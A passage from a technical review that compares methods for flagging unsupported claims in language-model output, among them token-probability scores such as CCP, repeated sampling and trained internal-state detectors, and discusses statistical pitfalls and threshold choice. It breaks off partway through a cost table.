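| Claim probability and token entropy | 16 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Claim probability and P(True) | 14 | 8 | 0 | 6 |

These 16 trials are not independent, because several use the same models and the same kind of biography. Many of the individual gaps are also too small to mean much. Fadeeva and some of CCP's other inventors also worked on Vashurin and colleagues' benchmark. The most convincing support for CCP comes from Dentan and colleagues, who were proposing a rival score and still found that CCP had the best ROC-AUC.

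CCP's median lead over claim probability is 0.07. The lead is smaller on the short answers (0.03 or 0.04) than on biographies, possibly because the rule-based pieces contain less information that CCP can use.

Claim probability beats perplexity nearly every time, but usually by 0.03 or less, and some of that difference may be due to length. Neither claim probability nor entropy is better overall. The choice between them matters more at the top of the ranking, where entropy did far better on the hand-labelled short answers. P(True) is harder to place because its results vary so much, even for the same model. For Mistral, its ROC-AUC was 0.53 in one study and 0.62 in the other, so it is worth testing P(True) on the intended model before relying on it.

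PMI has the weakest results, but they come from only one study. SAR did slightly better than the plain scores in both comparisons of short answers, but it did worse than CCP. Kernel Token Contradiction did about as well as SAR on ROC-AUC, but so far only its inventors have tested it.

### Small and old models

Most of the models in these tests are small and now old. The open models that wrote biographies have 6 to 13 billion parameters, and those in *MUCH* have 3 to 8 billion. The 16 models that Dentan and colleagues tested include Pythia, Bloom and Falcon, which date from 2023 or earlier.

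CCP had its two lowest ROC-AUCs on the strongest models tested, 0.56 for GPT-4 and 0.58 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Fadeeva and colleagues suggest that this was because OpenAI returned only five alternatives per token. But claim probability, which doesn't use the alternatives, reached only 0.55 and 0.54 on the same models. These models may be more confident when they are wrong, as the experiments on instruction-tuned models described earlier suggest. The GPT-4 result is based on only 15 unsupported claims, so it is weak evidence.

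*HalluEntity* found almost no benefit from using a larger model to score the text. Average log probability had a ROC-AUC of 0.568 with Llama 3 8B and 0.574 with Llama 3 70B. Neither model had written the text, so this result does not show how well a large model's probabilities indicate errors in its own writing.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports claim-level areas for newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 4. Its scores are based on comparing a claim with other responses, asking questions about the claim, or having the model state its confidence. They do not include CCP or claim probability, so the order in the tables above remains untested on models of that generation.

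## Repeated sampling and trained detectors as alternatives

Claim probability, entropy and CCP all use the token probabilities of a single answer. Two other approaches use more information. Repeated sampling has the model answer the same prompt several more times and checks whether each claim appears again. A trained detector is a small classifier that learns from labelled claims which internal states of the model accompany errors. Sampling needs extra generation and a detector needs labelled data, so it matters how much either one improves on token scores. Measuring that improvement requires testing the method and token scores on the same text, which few researchers have done.

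### Checking a claim against other answers

Sampling methods assume that a model tends to repeat facts it has learned, while its guesses vary from one answer to the next. To check a biography of Madonna, one could sample ten more from the model with the same prompt. If nine of them also give Bay City as her birthplace, but only two mention that she has won 20 Grammys, the Grammy claim is more doubtful. This black-box method works without token probabilities, but it misses any error that the model repeats every time.

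With $m$ extra answers $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the uncertainty score of a claim $C$ is

$$U(C) = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \eta(y_j, C)$$

where $\eta$ measures, from 0 to 1, how well answer $y_j$ supports the claim. It can be the entailment probability from an NLI model, or a language model's yes-or-no judgement, counted as 1 or 0. With yes-or-no judgements, the average is the share of answers that support the claim, which researchers call self-consistency.

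An extra answer that never mentions the Grammys doesn't contradict the claim about them, and it isn't obvious that the omission should lower the claim's score. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, published in February 2026, compared three choices of $\eta$. With plain entailment, an omission lowers the score. It doesn't with the probability of no contradiction, or with a ratio that leaves out neutral cases, much as CCP does. On biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the ROC-AUC was 0.79 for entailment, 0.72 for the probability of no contradiction and 0.77 for the ratio. Entailment was the best of the three for every model and data set, so omissions from a model's other answers help predict whether a claim is supported. This may be because models mention well-known facts more consistently, and Wikipedia is also more likely to confirm those facts.

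### Adding the links between claims

*Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) extends self-consistency to use the connections between claims. The researchers sampled five or ten answers from a model, split five of them into claims, and merged the claims into one list without duplicates. They built a graph with a node for each answer and each claim, and a link wherever an answer supports a claim.

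The number of links at a claim's node is the number of answers that support it, so self-consistency is the simplest graph score. The best one was closeness centrality. In a connected graph, it is the number of other nodes divided by the sum of the shortest distances to them. Here is an invented example with three answers:

| Claim | Answers that support it | Self-consistency | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
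| Madonna is a singer | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| She was born in Bay City | 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| She studied dance | 1 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| She has won 20 Grammys | 3 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The last two claims have the same self-consistency score. The claim about dance ranks as safer on closeness because it appears in the same answer as the birthplace, which a second answer also gives.

With ten answers, closeness scored 0.02 to 0.05 higher than self-consistency in ROC-AUC for all three models on both question sets, and 0.04 to 0.12 higher in PR-AUC with false claims as the positive class. In the 2026 comparison, however, graph scores and plain entailment differed by at most 0.01. Ties probably explain much of the difference between these results, since yes-or-no judgements produce many ties and averages of entailment probabilities produce few. Jiang and colleagues also found that self-consistency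 usually improved when they broke its ties by adding the model's stated confidence.

Jiang and colleagues did not test any scores computed from the original answer's token probabilities. They did test P(True), and its ROC-AUC was 0.08 to 0.25 lower than that of self-consistency. But they estimated P(True) by asking the model repeatedly, and reading the probability of "True" directly might have worked better.

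### Accuracy and cost with five models

The 2026 comparison used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model answered 500 biography prompts and 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, then answered each one ten more times. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The researchers dropped subjective claims.

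The table gives the range of ROC-AUC across the five models, using each model's best score of each kind. The last column shows the number of extra generations per answer when ten samples are used.

| Kind of score | Biographies | Science and geography | Extra generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support from other answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 11 |
| Graph scores | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | 31 |
| Questions about each claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | about 176 |
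| Whole sentences, best score | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 | 10 or more |

The best score on claims ranged from 0.67, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on science and geography, to 0.80, for Gemini 2.5 Flash on biographies. No score on sentences exceeded 0.716. Sentences are harder to rank because many mix right and wrong claims. Depending on the set, the grader accepted 65% to 79% of claims but only 35% to 58% of sentences.

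The question-based method turns each claim into a question, has the model answer it six times and checks whether the answers agree. It required the most computation and was the least accurate method. The researchers give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". Asked for her profession, a model could correctly answer "comedian" or "writer", so disagreement between its answers doesn't indicate an error. CCP has a similar problem with facts that can have several true values.

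Of the simplest method's 11 generations, one splits the text into claims, which token scores on claims often need too, and the other ten are full answers. Five answers would probably be enough, since going from one extra answer to three raised ROC-AUC by 0.05 to 0.07, while going beyond five usually added less than 0.01. Five extra answers still take about five times as much generation as the original, not counting any entailment checks. CCP took about twice the generation time at its slowest on a graphics card, and claim probability took almost no time.

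The study's PR-AUCs look very high, but they treat supported claims as the positive class. The paper doesn't say this, but it follows from the reported results. For GPT-4o's biographies, 20.8% of the claims were unsupported, and entailment had a ROC-AUC of 0.72 and a PR-AUC of 0.90. If unsupported claims were the positive class, the PR-AUC could be at most 0.77, the upper limit given earlier. The 0.90 should therefore be compared with the 0.79 expected from random guessing, which is the share of supported claims.

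The study's range of 0.67 to 0.80 for sampling does not show that sampling works better than CCP, whose median was 0.67. The study did not test token scores on individual claims, and its models, questions and labels differ from those in the CCP tests.

### Sampling and token probabilities on the same answers

The researchers did compare the two approaches on whole answers. Their token score was the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, which ranks answers exactly as perplexity does. Their sampling score was the average entailment score of the answer's claims. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each score and the share of an answer's claims that were supported. A correlation of 1 means the two rank the answers identically, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

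| Questions and score | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, token probability | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Biographies, sampling | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Science and geography, token probability | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Science and geography, sampling | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

For the two GPT models, the token score did about as well as entailment with ten extra answers, and slightly better in three of the four cases. Scoring by contradiction instead of entailment worked better on the science and geography questions (0.50 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.32 for GPT-4o) but much worse on the biographies (0.38 and 0.24). No sampling score was reliably better on both the questions and the biographies.

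Token probability was useless for Gemini 2.5 Pro, possibly because this model reasons before it answers. If it chooses a birth year during its reasoning, it may then write that year with high probability whether or not the year is correct. This explanation is a guess, but it should be tested properly because most leading models now reason before they answer.

A year earlier, two of the same researchers, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), compared the approaches on short answers in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro answer 1,000 questions from each of six sets, with 15 extra answers per question. They tested six sampling scores and two token scores, the geometric mean and the minimum of the token probabilities. The best sampling score had a higher F1 than the best token score on all six sets, by 0.01 to 0.07.

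This is a small gain for 15 extra answers, and part of it may come from choosing the best of six scores instead of two. F1 also overstates the results because correct answers were the positive class. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems, about 70% of the answers were correct, so accepting every answer would give an F1 of 0.82. The best token score reached 0.86 and the best sampling score 0.89.

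On this evidence, sampling is worth the extra computation when token probabilities are unavailable or uninformative, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they are informative, sampling has little or no advantage on whole answers. Neither comparison establishes whether sampling is worthwhile for single claims.

### Classifiers that read internal states

At every layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. The simplest trained detector takes one such list $\mathbf{h}$ and computes a weighted sum:

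$$P(\text{supported}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training on labelled claims sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ but doesn't change the language model.

A claim has many tokens and a model has many layers, so a detector has to choose among them or combine them. INTRA, which Vazhentsev and colleagues introduced in March 2026, combines them. It first averages the hidden states of the claim's tokens at each layer, with learned weights that favour the informative tokens. A separate classifier for each layer then estimates whether the claim is true. Finally, INTRA puts the estimates from the middle third of the layers on a common scale and combines them by regression. With Llama 3.1 8B, INTRA averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.777 over nine data sets, compared with 0.744 for layer 16 alone.

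Other detectors use attention weights, which show how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. UHead, for example, is a small add-on network that combines attention weights with token probabilities. Its developers call this type of add-on an uncertainty head.

Once trained, a detector adds little computation. Vazhentsev and colleagues measured 56 milliseconds per claim for INTRA, 30 for claim probability and 563 for CCP. However, INTRA is a white-box method, so outside users can't apply it to closed models.

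### Trained detectors and claim probability on the same claims

Vazhentsev and colleagues also provide the most useful comparison of trained detectors with token scores, since they tested both on the same claims and treated hallucinated claims as positive. They trained INTRA and most of the other detectors only on claims made from PopQA, a set of simple questions about popular and obscure subjects, so the other eight data sets were new to these detectors. Each cell below gives the ROC-AUC of claim probability, then that of INTRA.

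| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, as in training | 0.78 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.84 |
| Facts about companies | 0.75 / 0.93 | 0.68 / 0.84 | 0.65 / 0.76 |
| Long answers, popular subjects | 0.70 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.60 | 0.66 / 0.62 |
| Long answers, rare subjects | 0.70 / 0.74 | 0.72 / 0.69 | 0.67 / 0.70 |
| Real-world claims checked by people | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.64 / 0.56 |
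| Average of the eight new sets | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.66 / 0.68 |

On PopQA, training raised ROC-AUC by 0.11 to 0.13, more than CCP usually gains over claim probability. On the new sets, the average gain was only 0.02 to 0.05, and INTRA won 15 of the 24 comparisons. Much of the average gain comes from simple templated statements, such as those about companies. The researchers suspect that detector designs are overfitted to these sets because many earlier papers used them.

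The two long-answer rows matter most for flagging claims in long answers. In those rows, claim probability beat INTRA for all three models on popular subjects, but for only one on rare subjects. Training on short factual questions therefore didn't reliably help with claims taken from longer text.

The token scores may also have been at a disadvantage. Every method scored each claim as a separate sentence, without the prompt or the answer it came from. As with the proxy scoring described earlier, the probabilities don't come from the original generation. CCP lost its usual lead under these conditions, averaging 0.70 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.72 for claim probability. The comparison is fair for checking isolated claims, but it doesn't show that INTRA would beat CCP on a model's own running text.

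### Training data and new subjects

The results for UHead suggest that training data matters as much as design. Its developers trained it on claims from long answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.71 on popular subjects and 0.74 on rare ones, while claim probability scored 0.70 on both. On popular subjects, its PR-AUC was 0.63, against 0.40 for claim probability, although that data set comes from UHead's developers. On PopQA, claim probability did better, scoring 0.78 against UHead's 0.66.

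A detector also has to be fitted to one model, because hidden states and attention weights mean different things in different models. Vazhentsev and colleagues could test UHead on only one of their three models because its developers had released no version for the other two. A provider that changes its model would have to retrain the detector on the new model's output.

Training a detector takes many labelled claims. Mistakes by the model that labels them are a greater risk than with an untrained score, because the detector can learn to repeat them. The repeated mistakes will then count as correct on a test set labelled by the same model.

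### Two Persian medical heads and their floors

Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues (2026), in *Gaokerena*, applied the method to a new language and subject. They built two Persian medical models with 8 billion parameters and trained a head for each, following UHead's design. They first tried translating the English training data, but the translation changed meanings and made it harder to match claims to tokens, so they started again in Persian. Both models answered the same 1,600 medical questions. One produced 60,434 claims and the other 54,209, all of which DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled.

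The heads read attention weights from every layer and the four highest token probabilities at each position. The researchers held back 50 answers per model for the final test in August 2026, and printed the floor for PR-AUC in the same table as the results:

| | Gaokerena-V | Gaokerena-R |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.785 | 0.781 |
| PR-AUC | 0.482 | 0.465 |
| Base rate (PR-AUC of a random ranking) | 0.2095 | 0.1746 |
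| PR-AUC divided by base rate | 2.30 | 2.66 |

More papers should report results this way, because readers can see at once that both heads are well above chance and that the second column, where PR-AUC is lower, also has a lower base rate.

The ratios are less helpful for comparing the two heads because the highest possible ratio is different for each. Ghassabi and colleagues write that the order reverses once each PR-AUC is judged against its own floor, but when the PR-AUCs are rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect performance is 1, they are almost equal, at 0.34 and 0.35. This agrees with the researchers' conclusion from the ROC-AUCs that the heads work about equally well.

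The table doesn't include a token score on the same claims. The heads take token probabilities as part of their input, so computing claim probability or entropy as well would have taken little extra work. Without that row, readers can't tell how much of the 0.785 comes from the training and how much the probabilities alone would have achieved.

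## Checking whether a difference between methods is real

Many of the gaps between scores in the last two sections are only a few hundredths of ROC-AUC. Gaps that small can come from chance, from mixing different groups of claims, from choosing settings on the test data, or from a shortcut such as the length of a claim. Chance is the easiest to check, because a first estimate of its effect needs only the ROC-AUC and the number of claims in each class.

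### Sampling error

On 100 hand-labelled claims, Fadeeva and colleagues found a ROC-AUC of 0.78 for CCP and 0.72 for FActScore. They take this as a sign that uncertainty scores can be a strong alternative to checking claims against an outside source. But only about 30 of the 100 claims were unsupported. A formula published by Hanley and McNeil in 1982 estimates the standard error of a ROC-AUC $A$ from $m$ unsupported and $n$ supported claims:

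$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{mn}}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

With $A = 0.78$, $m = 30$ and $n = 70$, the standard error is about 0.055, so a 95% interval for CCP is 0.67 to 0.89. The gap of 0.06 is about one standard error, and FActScore's figure is also uncertain by about 0.05.

Both methods judged the same claims, so their sampling errors are probably correlated. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two standard errors and $r$ is the correlation, the standard error of the difference is

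$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2 r s_1 s_2}$$

This gives 0.074 if $r = 0$ and 0.052 if $r = 0.5$. The gap would be significant at the usual 5% level only if $r$ were above about 0.83, which seems unlikely for two methods that work so differently. CCP may well be better than FActScore, but 100 claims are too few to show it.

The correlation between two token scores is usually much higher, and the same study shows roughly how much this helps. With FActScore labels, CCP had a ROC-AUC of 0.66 on all 3,617 Vicuna claims, but 0.74 on what are presumably the 100 hand-labelled ones. The other four scores were also higher on the small sample, by 0.04 to 0.06, so it was probably easier for all five. CCP's lead over claim probability changed much less, from 0.06 to 0.09.

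A paired test looks only at the difference between two scores on the same claims. A paired bootstrap resamples the labelled claims with replacement, keeping the sample size the same, then computes the area under the curve for each score and records the difference. After a thousand or more draws, the middle 95% of the differences form an interval. If the interval includes zero, the test set doesn't show which score is better.

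*The First Token Knows* (2026) used such a test, resampling by question, to compare a confidence score based on the first token of an answer with three other methods. The comparison covered three models and two question sets, giving six cases. The score's lead was significant in all six cases against one method, but in only four against another and three against the last.

Checking whether two separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute for a paired test, because it ignores the pairing. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen methods on whole answers and found that the top method's interval overlapped at least one other method's on every data set. On finance questions, the top two had areas of 0.746 (0.67 to 0.82) and 0.735 (0.66 to 0.81). Pawar and colleagues are right to be cautious about such rankings, but a paired test can still find a reliable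 gap between two scores whose intervals overlap.

How reliably a test can detect a difference between methods depends mostly on the number of claims in the smaller class. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) asked two small models 200 trivia questions each, and they got only 12 and 5 right. The intervals for ROC-AUC were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide, so even a lead of 0.11 was not reliable. With 2,000 test items per task, the intervals in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) extended only about 0.02 to either side of the estimate.

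### Claims from the same response

The formula and the simple bootstrap both treat claims as independent, but claims from one response tend to be right or wrong together. For example, if a model writing a biography confuses two people with the same name, most of the biography will be wrong. Ghassabi and colleagues tested one of their Persian medical heads on 1,951 claims from only 50 responses, and they warn that the effective sample size is considerably smaller than the number of claims.

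For an average, the usual correction is to divide the number of claims by $1 + (k-1)\rho$, where $k$ is the number of claims per response and $\rho$ is the correlation between claims from the same response. With 39 claims per response and a correlation of 0.05, the 1,951 claims give about as much information as 670 independent ones. This is only a rough guide for ROC-AUC, which isn't an average over single claims.

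Resampling whole responses is safer than resampling single claims. Each resample draws 50 responses with replacement and keeps all the claims in each. If the resulting interval is much wider than the one from single claims, the original interval was too narrow. In *MUCH*, up to eight answers share a question, so the unit to draw is the question. Its 20,751 claims come from at most 806 questions.

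Small samples also make it hard to show that two methods are equally good. Ghassabi and colleagues concluded from ROC-AUCs of 0.785 and 0.781 that their two heads work about equally well. Even if all the claims were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.04 to 0.05. Correlated claims would probably make it wider, so one head could be several points better than the other.

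Resampling existing answers can't show how results would change if the model wrote new ones, as *OpenHalDet* (2026) points out about its own intervals. On the finance questions of Pawar and colleagues, the area of 0.735 was for TopK, a score computed from token probabilities across ten answers. In a new run with the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, TopK's area was 0.621, outside the original interval. Other settings may have changed between the runs, but generating the text at least twice would be worthwhile before relying on a small difference between methods.

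### Mixing models and languages

A score can have a good ROC-AUC on a mixed test set without being able to tell right from wrong claims by any one model. Suppose models A and B each write 100 claims. Half of A's claims are unsupported, but only 10% of B's. The score is always higher for A's claims than for B's, and within each model it is random. The pooled set has 60 unsupported and 140 supported claims, which make 8,400 pairs:

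| Unsupported claim from | Supported claim from | Pairs | In the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| A | B | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| B | A | 500 | 0 |
| B | B | 900 | 450 |
| Total | | 8,400 | 6,200 |

The pooled ROC-AUC is 6,200/8,400 = 0.74, although it is 0.5 for each model separately. The pooled PR-AUC would be about 0.48, above the base rate of 0.30. If B's claims had the higher scores instead, the pooled ROC-AUC would be 0.26, so pooling can also hide a useful score.

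This effect may have raised the areas under the curve on *MUCH*, because its models and languages have very different error rates. The share of answers with at least one wrong claim ranges from 38% for Llama 3.2 3B in English to 87% for Gemma in German. A score that only identified which model wrote a claim would reach a ROC-AUC of about 0.65, based on the rough error rates per model given earlier and assuming that every answer has the same number of claims. Some of the real scores may benefit from this more than others.

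The remedy is to compute the area under the ROC curve separately for each model and language and average the results, or to count only pairs of claims from the same group. A pooled area well above the areas for the separate groups suggests that the score mainly distinguishes the groups. A tool that highlights single claims should also be tested on pairs from the same answer only, because a score that is high for every claim about obscure people may identify unreliable biographies without identifying the wrong claims in them.

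Pooling can change which method ranks first even when the groups are only parts of a cross-validation, in which researchers train a classifier on four fifths of the data and test it on the remaining fifth, once for each fifth. On a set of 30 long questions, Pawar and colleagues found that one trained method ranked first, with 0.731, when they averaged the five areas. When they pooled the predictions, it fell to 0.688 and a different method led with 0.728. Each part had only about six questions, so neither ranking is strong evidence that one method is better.

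### Settings chosen on the test data

Most scores have settings, such as the number of candidate tokens or the size of the NLI model. Trying many settings and reporting the best one favours lucky results. If 30 settings were equally good and had independent errors, the best would score about two standard errors above their true level. Real settings are usually similar, which makes the effect smaller.

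Dentan and colleagues chose the settings of Kernel Token Contradiction on their main set of hand-labelled answers. They kept the seven best settings by ROC-AUC and the seven best by PR-AUC, which made eight in all because the two lists overlapped. This shows that the method can do well on those answers with well-chosen settings, but not how well it would do with settings chosen in advance.

Their test on a second set, with the settings unchanged, comes closer to answering that. With each method's best setting from the main set, the lead over token entropy among the most uncertain claims is smaller on the second set but still clear, so it isn't just a product of tuning. The lead over CCP disappears. Tuning may have created that lead, but the second set also has automatic labels, so it's hard to tell whether the tuning or the labels explain the change. Both sets also draw on the same pool of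 questions, so the second isn't entirely new.

The eight settings also ranked differently on the two sets. The best setting on the second set had been seventh on the main set, and the third best on the main set came last on the second. The differences among these settings are therefore probably mostly noise and give little reason to prefer one to another.

*MUCH* also compared settings on the benchmark itself, but that can't explain CCP's lead over entropy. CCP's ROC-AUC ranged only from 0.766 to 0.775 over six settings, and entropy's from 0.733 to 0.737 over three.

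Choosing a score's direction on the test data is a mild form of tuning. *OpenHalDet* fixes the direction of each score on the full test set. If that means keeping whichever direction gives an area under the ROC curve above 0.5, a score with no predictive value will look slightly useful, averaging about 0.55 on a set with 30 unsupported and 70 supported claims.

Ghassabi and colleagues handled this better by choosing each head's final version on 92 validation responses and using the 50 test responses only once. One head had a PR-AUC of 0.491 in validation and 0.482 in the test, and the other had 0.411 and 0.465. A lead that disappears in such a test was probably due to tuning or luck, though with so few responses a real lead could disappear too.

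### Length and position

A score may also find errors by measuring something simpler than uncertainty, such as the length of a claim or its position in the text. Suppose 10% of the claims in the first half of each biography are unsupported, and 30% of those in the second half. Ranking every second-half claim as more likely to be unsupported than every first-half claim would give a ROC-AUC of 0.66, about what CCP achieves in a typical test.

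A claim's position clearly matters in the biographies that Fadeeva and colleagues studied, where every score's ROC-AUC fell as they included more of the text. They suspect that later facts are harder, and the share of supported claims did fall as the Vicuna biographies went on.

Harder facts later in a text do not necessarily lower ROC-AUC, and would even raise it for an uncertainty score that increased with position. A possible explanation for the lower ROC-AUC is that the models become more confident as they write, as Yeh and colleagues found within single sentences. If the same happens across a biography, late errors get lower uncertainty scores than correct early claims, which reduces ROC-AUC. One could test this by comparing each claim only with others from the same part of the text. If ROC-AUC recovers, the problem lies in comparing early claims with late ones.

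*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined the effect of length on whole answers to factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered questions from three sets, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. The table gives the average ROC-AUC when the prompt contained five worked examples. Semantic entropy, the last score, measures how widely the meanings of several sampled answers vary.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
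|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

Length alone beat perplexity on Mistral but did much worse than perplexity on Llama. The paper's claim that simple length measures rival complex detectors is therefore fair for some models and methods, but not in general.

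Weak labels made answer length look far better at detecting wrong answers than it is. Many earlier studies counted an answer as wrong if it shared too few words with a short reference answer, as measured by ROUGE-L. Long answers tend to fail this test even when they are correct. For example, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" has little overlap with the reference "1813". On one question set, with no examples in the prompt, 7.8% of Mistral's answers were counted as correct using ROUGE-L and 39.0% using GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Switching from the ROUGE-L labels to the judge's lowered the ROC-AUC of length from 0.934 to 0.634 and that of perplexity from 0.852 to 0.584.

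The paper reports a 45.9% drop for perplexity, but that percentage comes from dividing the difference by the lower figure. Relative to the original 0.852, the drop is about 31%, which is still large enough to change which methods look worth using.

These results are for whole answers, and the test sets of claims described earlier don't use word overlap for their labels. But ranking claims by number of tokens alone, as suggested earlier, is still a useful check, and so is ranking them by position alone. If the area for either ranking is close to a score's area, it is worth comparing the methods again among claims of similar length or from the same part of the text. If a method's lead disappears in that comparison, the lead came from length or position.

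*PARALLAX* (2026) applies a similar rule to trained detectors. For any ROC-AUC above 0.85, it requires a bootstrap interval that stays above 0.80 and a lead of more than 0.05 over a baseline that uses only the text. It also shuffles the labels and checks that the average ROC-AUC falls to about 0.5. Shuffling can reveal a fault in the code, but it can't detect a shortcut such as length, because it breaks the link between length and error along with every other link. The comparison with the baseline is more useful than shuffling.

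### Areas from different models

When each model writes its own text, two models' ROC-AUCs are computed on different claims, so the model with the higher score doesn't necessarily have more informative probabilities. On the English biographies with FActScore labels, CCP had a ROC-AUC of 0.71 for Jais 13b and 0.66 for Mistral 7b. The score for Jais may be higher only because Jais stopped earlier. It wrote about 14 claims per biography, while Mistral wrote about 38, and ROC-AUC fell as Fadeeva and colleagues included more sentences.

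Comparing both models on the first few claims of each biography would remove some of this difference, but the claims would still differ. One model's claims may be mostly dates and the other's mostly vague praise. Having both models score the same finished text would solve that problem, but it would test proxy scoring instead.

Access to the models can differ as well. Pawar and colleagues got five candidate tokens per position from GPT-4.1-mini but only one from GPT-5.4. On their financial summaries, a score based on the similarity of sampled answers rose from 0.468 with GPT-4.1-mini to 0.750 with GPT-5.4. That score doesn't use token probabilities, so the number of candidates can't explain the rise. The researchers still warn against attributing the rise to the newer model's greater ability.

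Differences between two scores are easier to interpret when both are computed on the same model's claims, because the text and labels are the same. On the English biographies, CCP's lead over claim probability varied much less between models (0.04 to 0.07) than its area did (0.58 to 0.71). If one score does better than another on one model but worse on a different model, an average over models will hide this, and the only safe choice is to test on the model that will be used.

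## Setting a threshold and flagging claims in use

A tool that flags claims uses one threshold, so its users get the results at one point on the ROC curve, regardless of the area under it. In *MUCH*, CCP had a ROC-AUC of 0.772. It caught 48% of the unsupported claims at a false positive rate of 10%, and 23.5% at a precision of 80%. *MUCH* considers both figures too low for reliable use.

### What the two points mean for 1,000 claims

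The base rate in *MUCH* is about 30%, so the stricter of these thresholds, the one with 80% precision, has a false positive rate of about 2.5%. The table shows both thresholds applied to 1,000 claims at different base rates, with recall and the false positive rate held fixed.

| Base rate | Looser: correct flags | Looser: false flags | Looser: precision | Stricter: correct flags | Stricter: false flags | Stricter: precision |
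|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 144 | 70 | 67% | 71 | 18 | 80% |
| 20% | 96 | 80 | 55% | 47 | 20 | 70% |
| 5% | 24 | 95 | 20% | 12 | 24 | 33% |

At a base rate of 5%, the looser threshold misses 26 of the 50 unsupported claims, and four out of five of its flags are false. The stricter threshold gives two false flags for every correct one. Catching 48% of unsupported claims with 80% precision at this base rate would require a false positive rate of about 0.6%.

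These figures hold only if recall and the false positive rate stay the same on new text, and they may not. The filter in *MUCH* probably removed the harder claims. A low base rate also often means a better model, and the remaining errors may be ones the model makes with high confidence. Recall would then fall below 48%. The false positive rate could fall too, if the better model is also more confident about its correct claims. The table therefore shows only the effect of the base rate, not how CCP would perform on another model.

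### The best score depends on the threshold

On Dentan and colleagues' hand-labelled answers, CCP had the higher ROC-AUC, but Kernel Token Contradiction had the higher average precision up to a recall of 20% (0.78 against 0.69). On this evidence, someone who wants a few reliable flags would choose Kernel Token Contradiction.

That comparison uses each method's best result over all its settings, but a tool can run only one setting at a time:

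| Score and setting | ROC-AUC | Average precision up to 20% recall |
|---|---|---|
| CCP, best setting by ROC-AUC | 0.691 | 0.633 |
| CCP, best setting by precision | 0.650 | 0.686 |
| Kernel Token Contradiction, best by ROC-AUC | 0.680 | 0.748 |
| Kernel Token Contradiction, best by precision | 0.678 | 0.781 |
| Token entropy, best by precision | 0.670 | 0.704 |

CCP gets its best ROC-AUC with the largest NLI model, but its average precision among the top claims is then lower than that of plain token entropy. It gets its best precision with a medium-sized NLI model, but its ROC-AUC is then lower than entropy's. Kernel Token Contradiction stays close to its best on both measures with either of its two settings. This consistency is a better argument for Kernel Token Contradiction than the headline comparison, though it comes from the same answers the researchers used to choose the settings.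 On the larger set with automatic labels, CCP did well on both measures with a single setting.

The results also varied by language. In English, French and German, Kernel Token Contradiction had higher precision than CCP up to a recall of about 40%. In Spanish its lead was smaller, and CCP overtook it beyond 20% recall. Dentan and colleagues think this is because hallucinations were rarer in Spanish, which makes high precision harder to reach.

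Average precision up to 20% recall tends to be higher than the precision a user gets with the threshold set at 20% recall, because the average includes the top of the ranking, where precision is usually highest. On the automatically labelled answers, CCP's precision averaged 92% up to that recall with the settings used in *MUCH*. On nearly the same answers, *MUCH* found that precision had dropped to 80% by a recall of 23.5%. For choosing a score for a tool, precision at the intended recall, or recall at the intended precision, is more useful than the average.

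### Choosing the costs

Which threshold is best depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a false flag. If a miss costs $c_m$ and a false flag costs $c_f$, the expected cost per claim is

$$\pi(1-R)\,c_m + (1-\pi)F\,c_f$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate, $R$ is recall and $F$ is the false positive rate. Only the ratio of the two costs affects the choice. This table compares CCP's two operating points with flagging nothing and flagging everything, and shows when each is cheapest:

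| Cheapest option | Cost of a miss, in false flags, at a 20% base rate | At a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | below 0.4 | below 2 |
| Stricter threshold | 0.4 to 1.2 | 2 to 5.8 |
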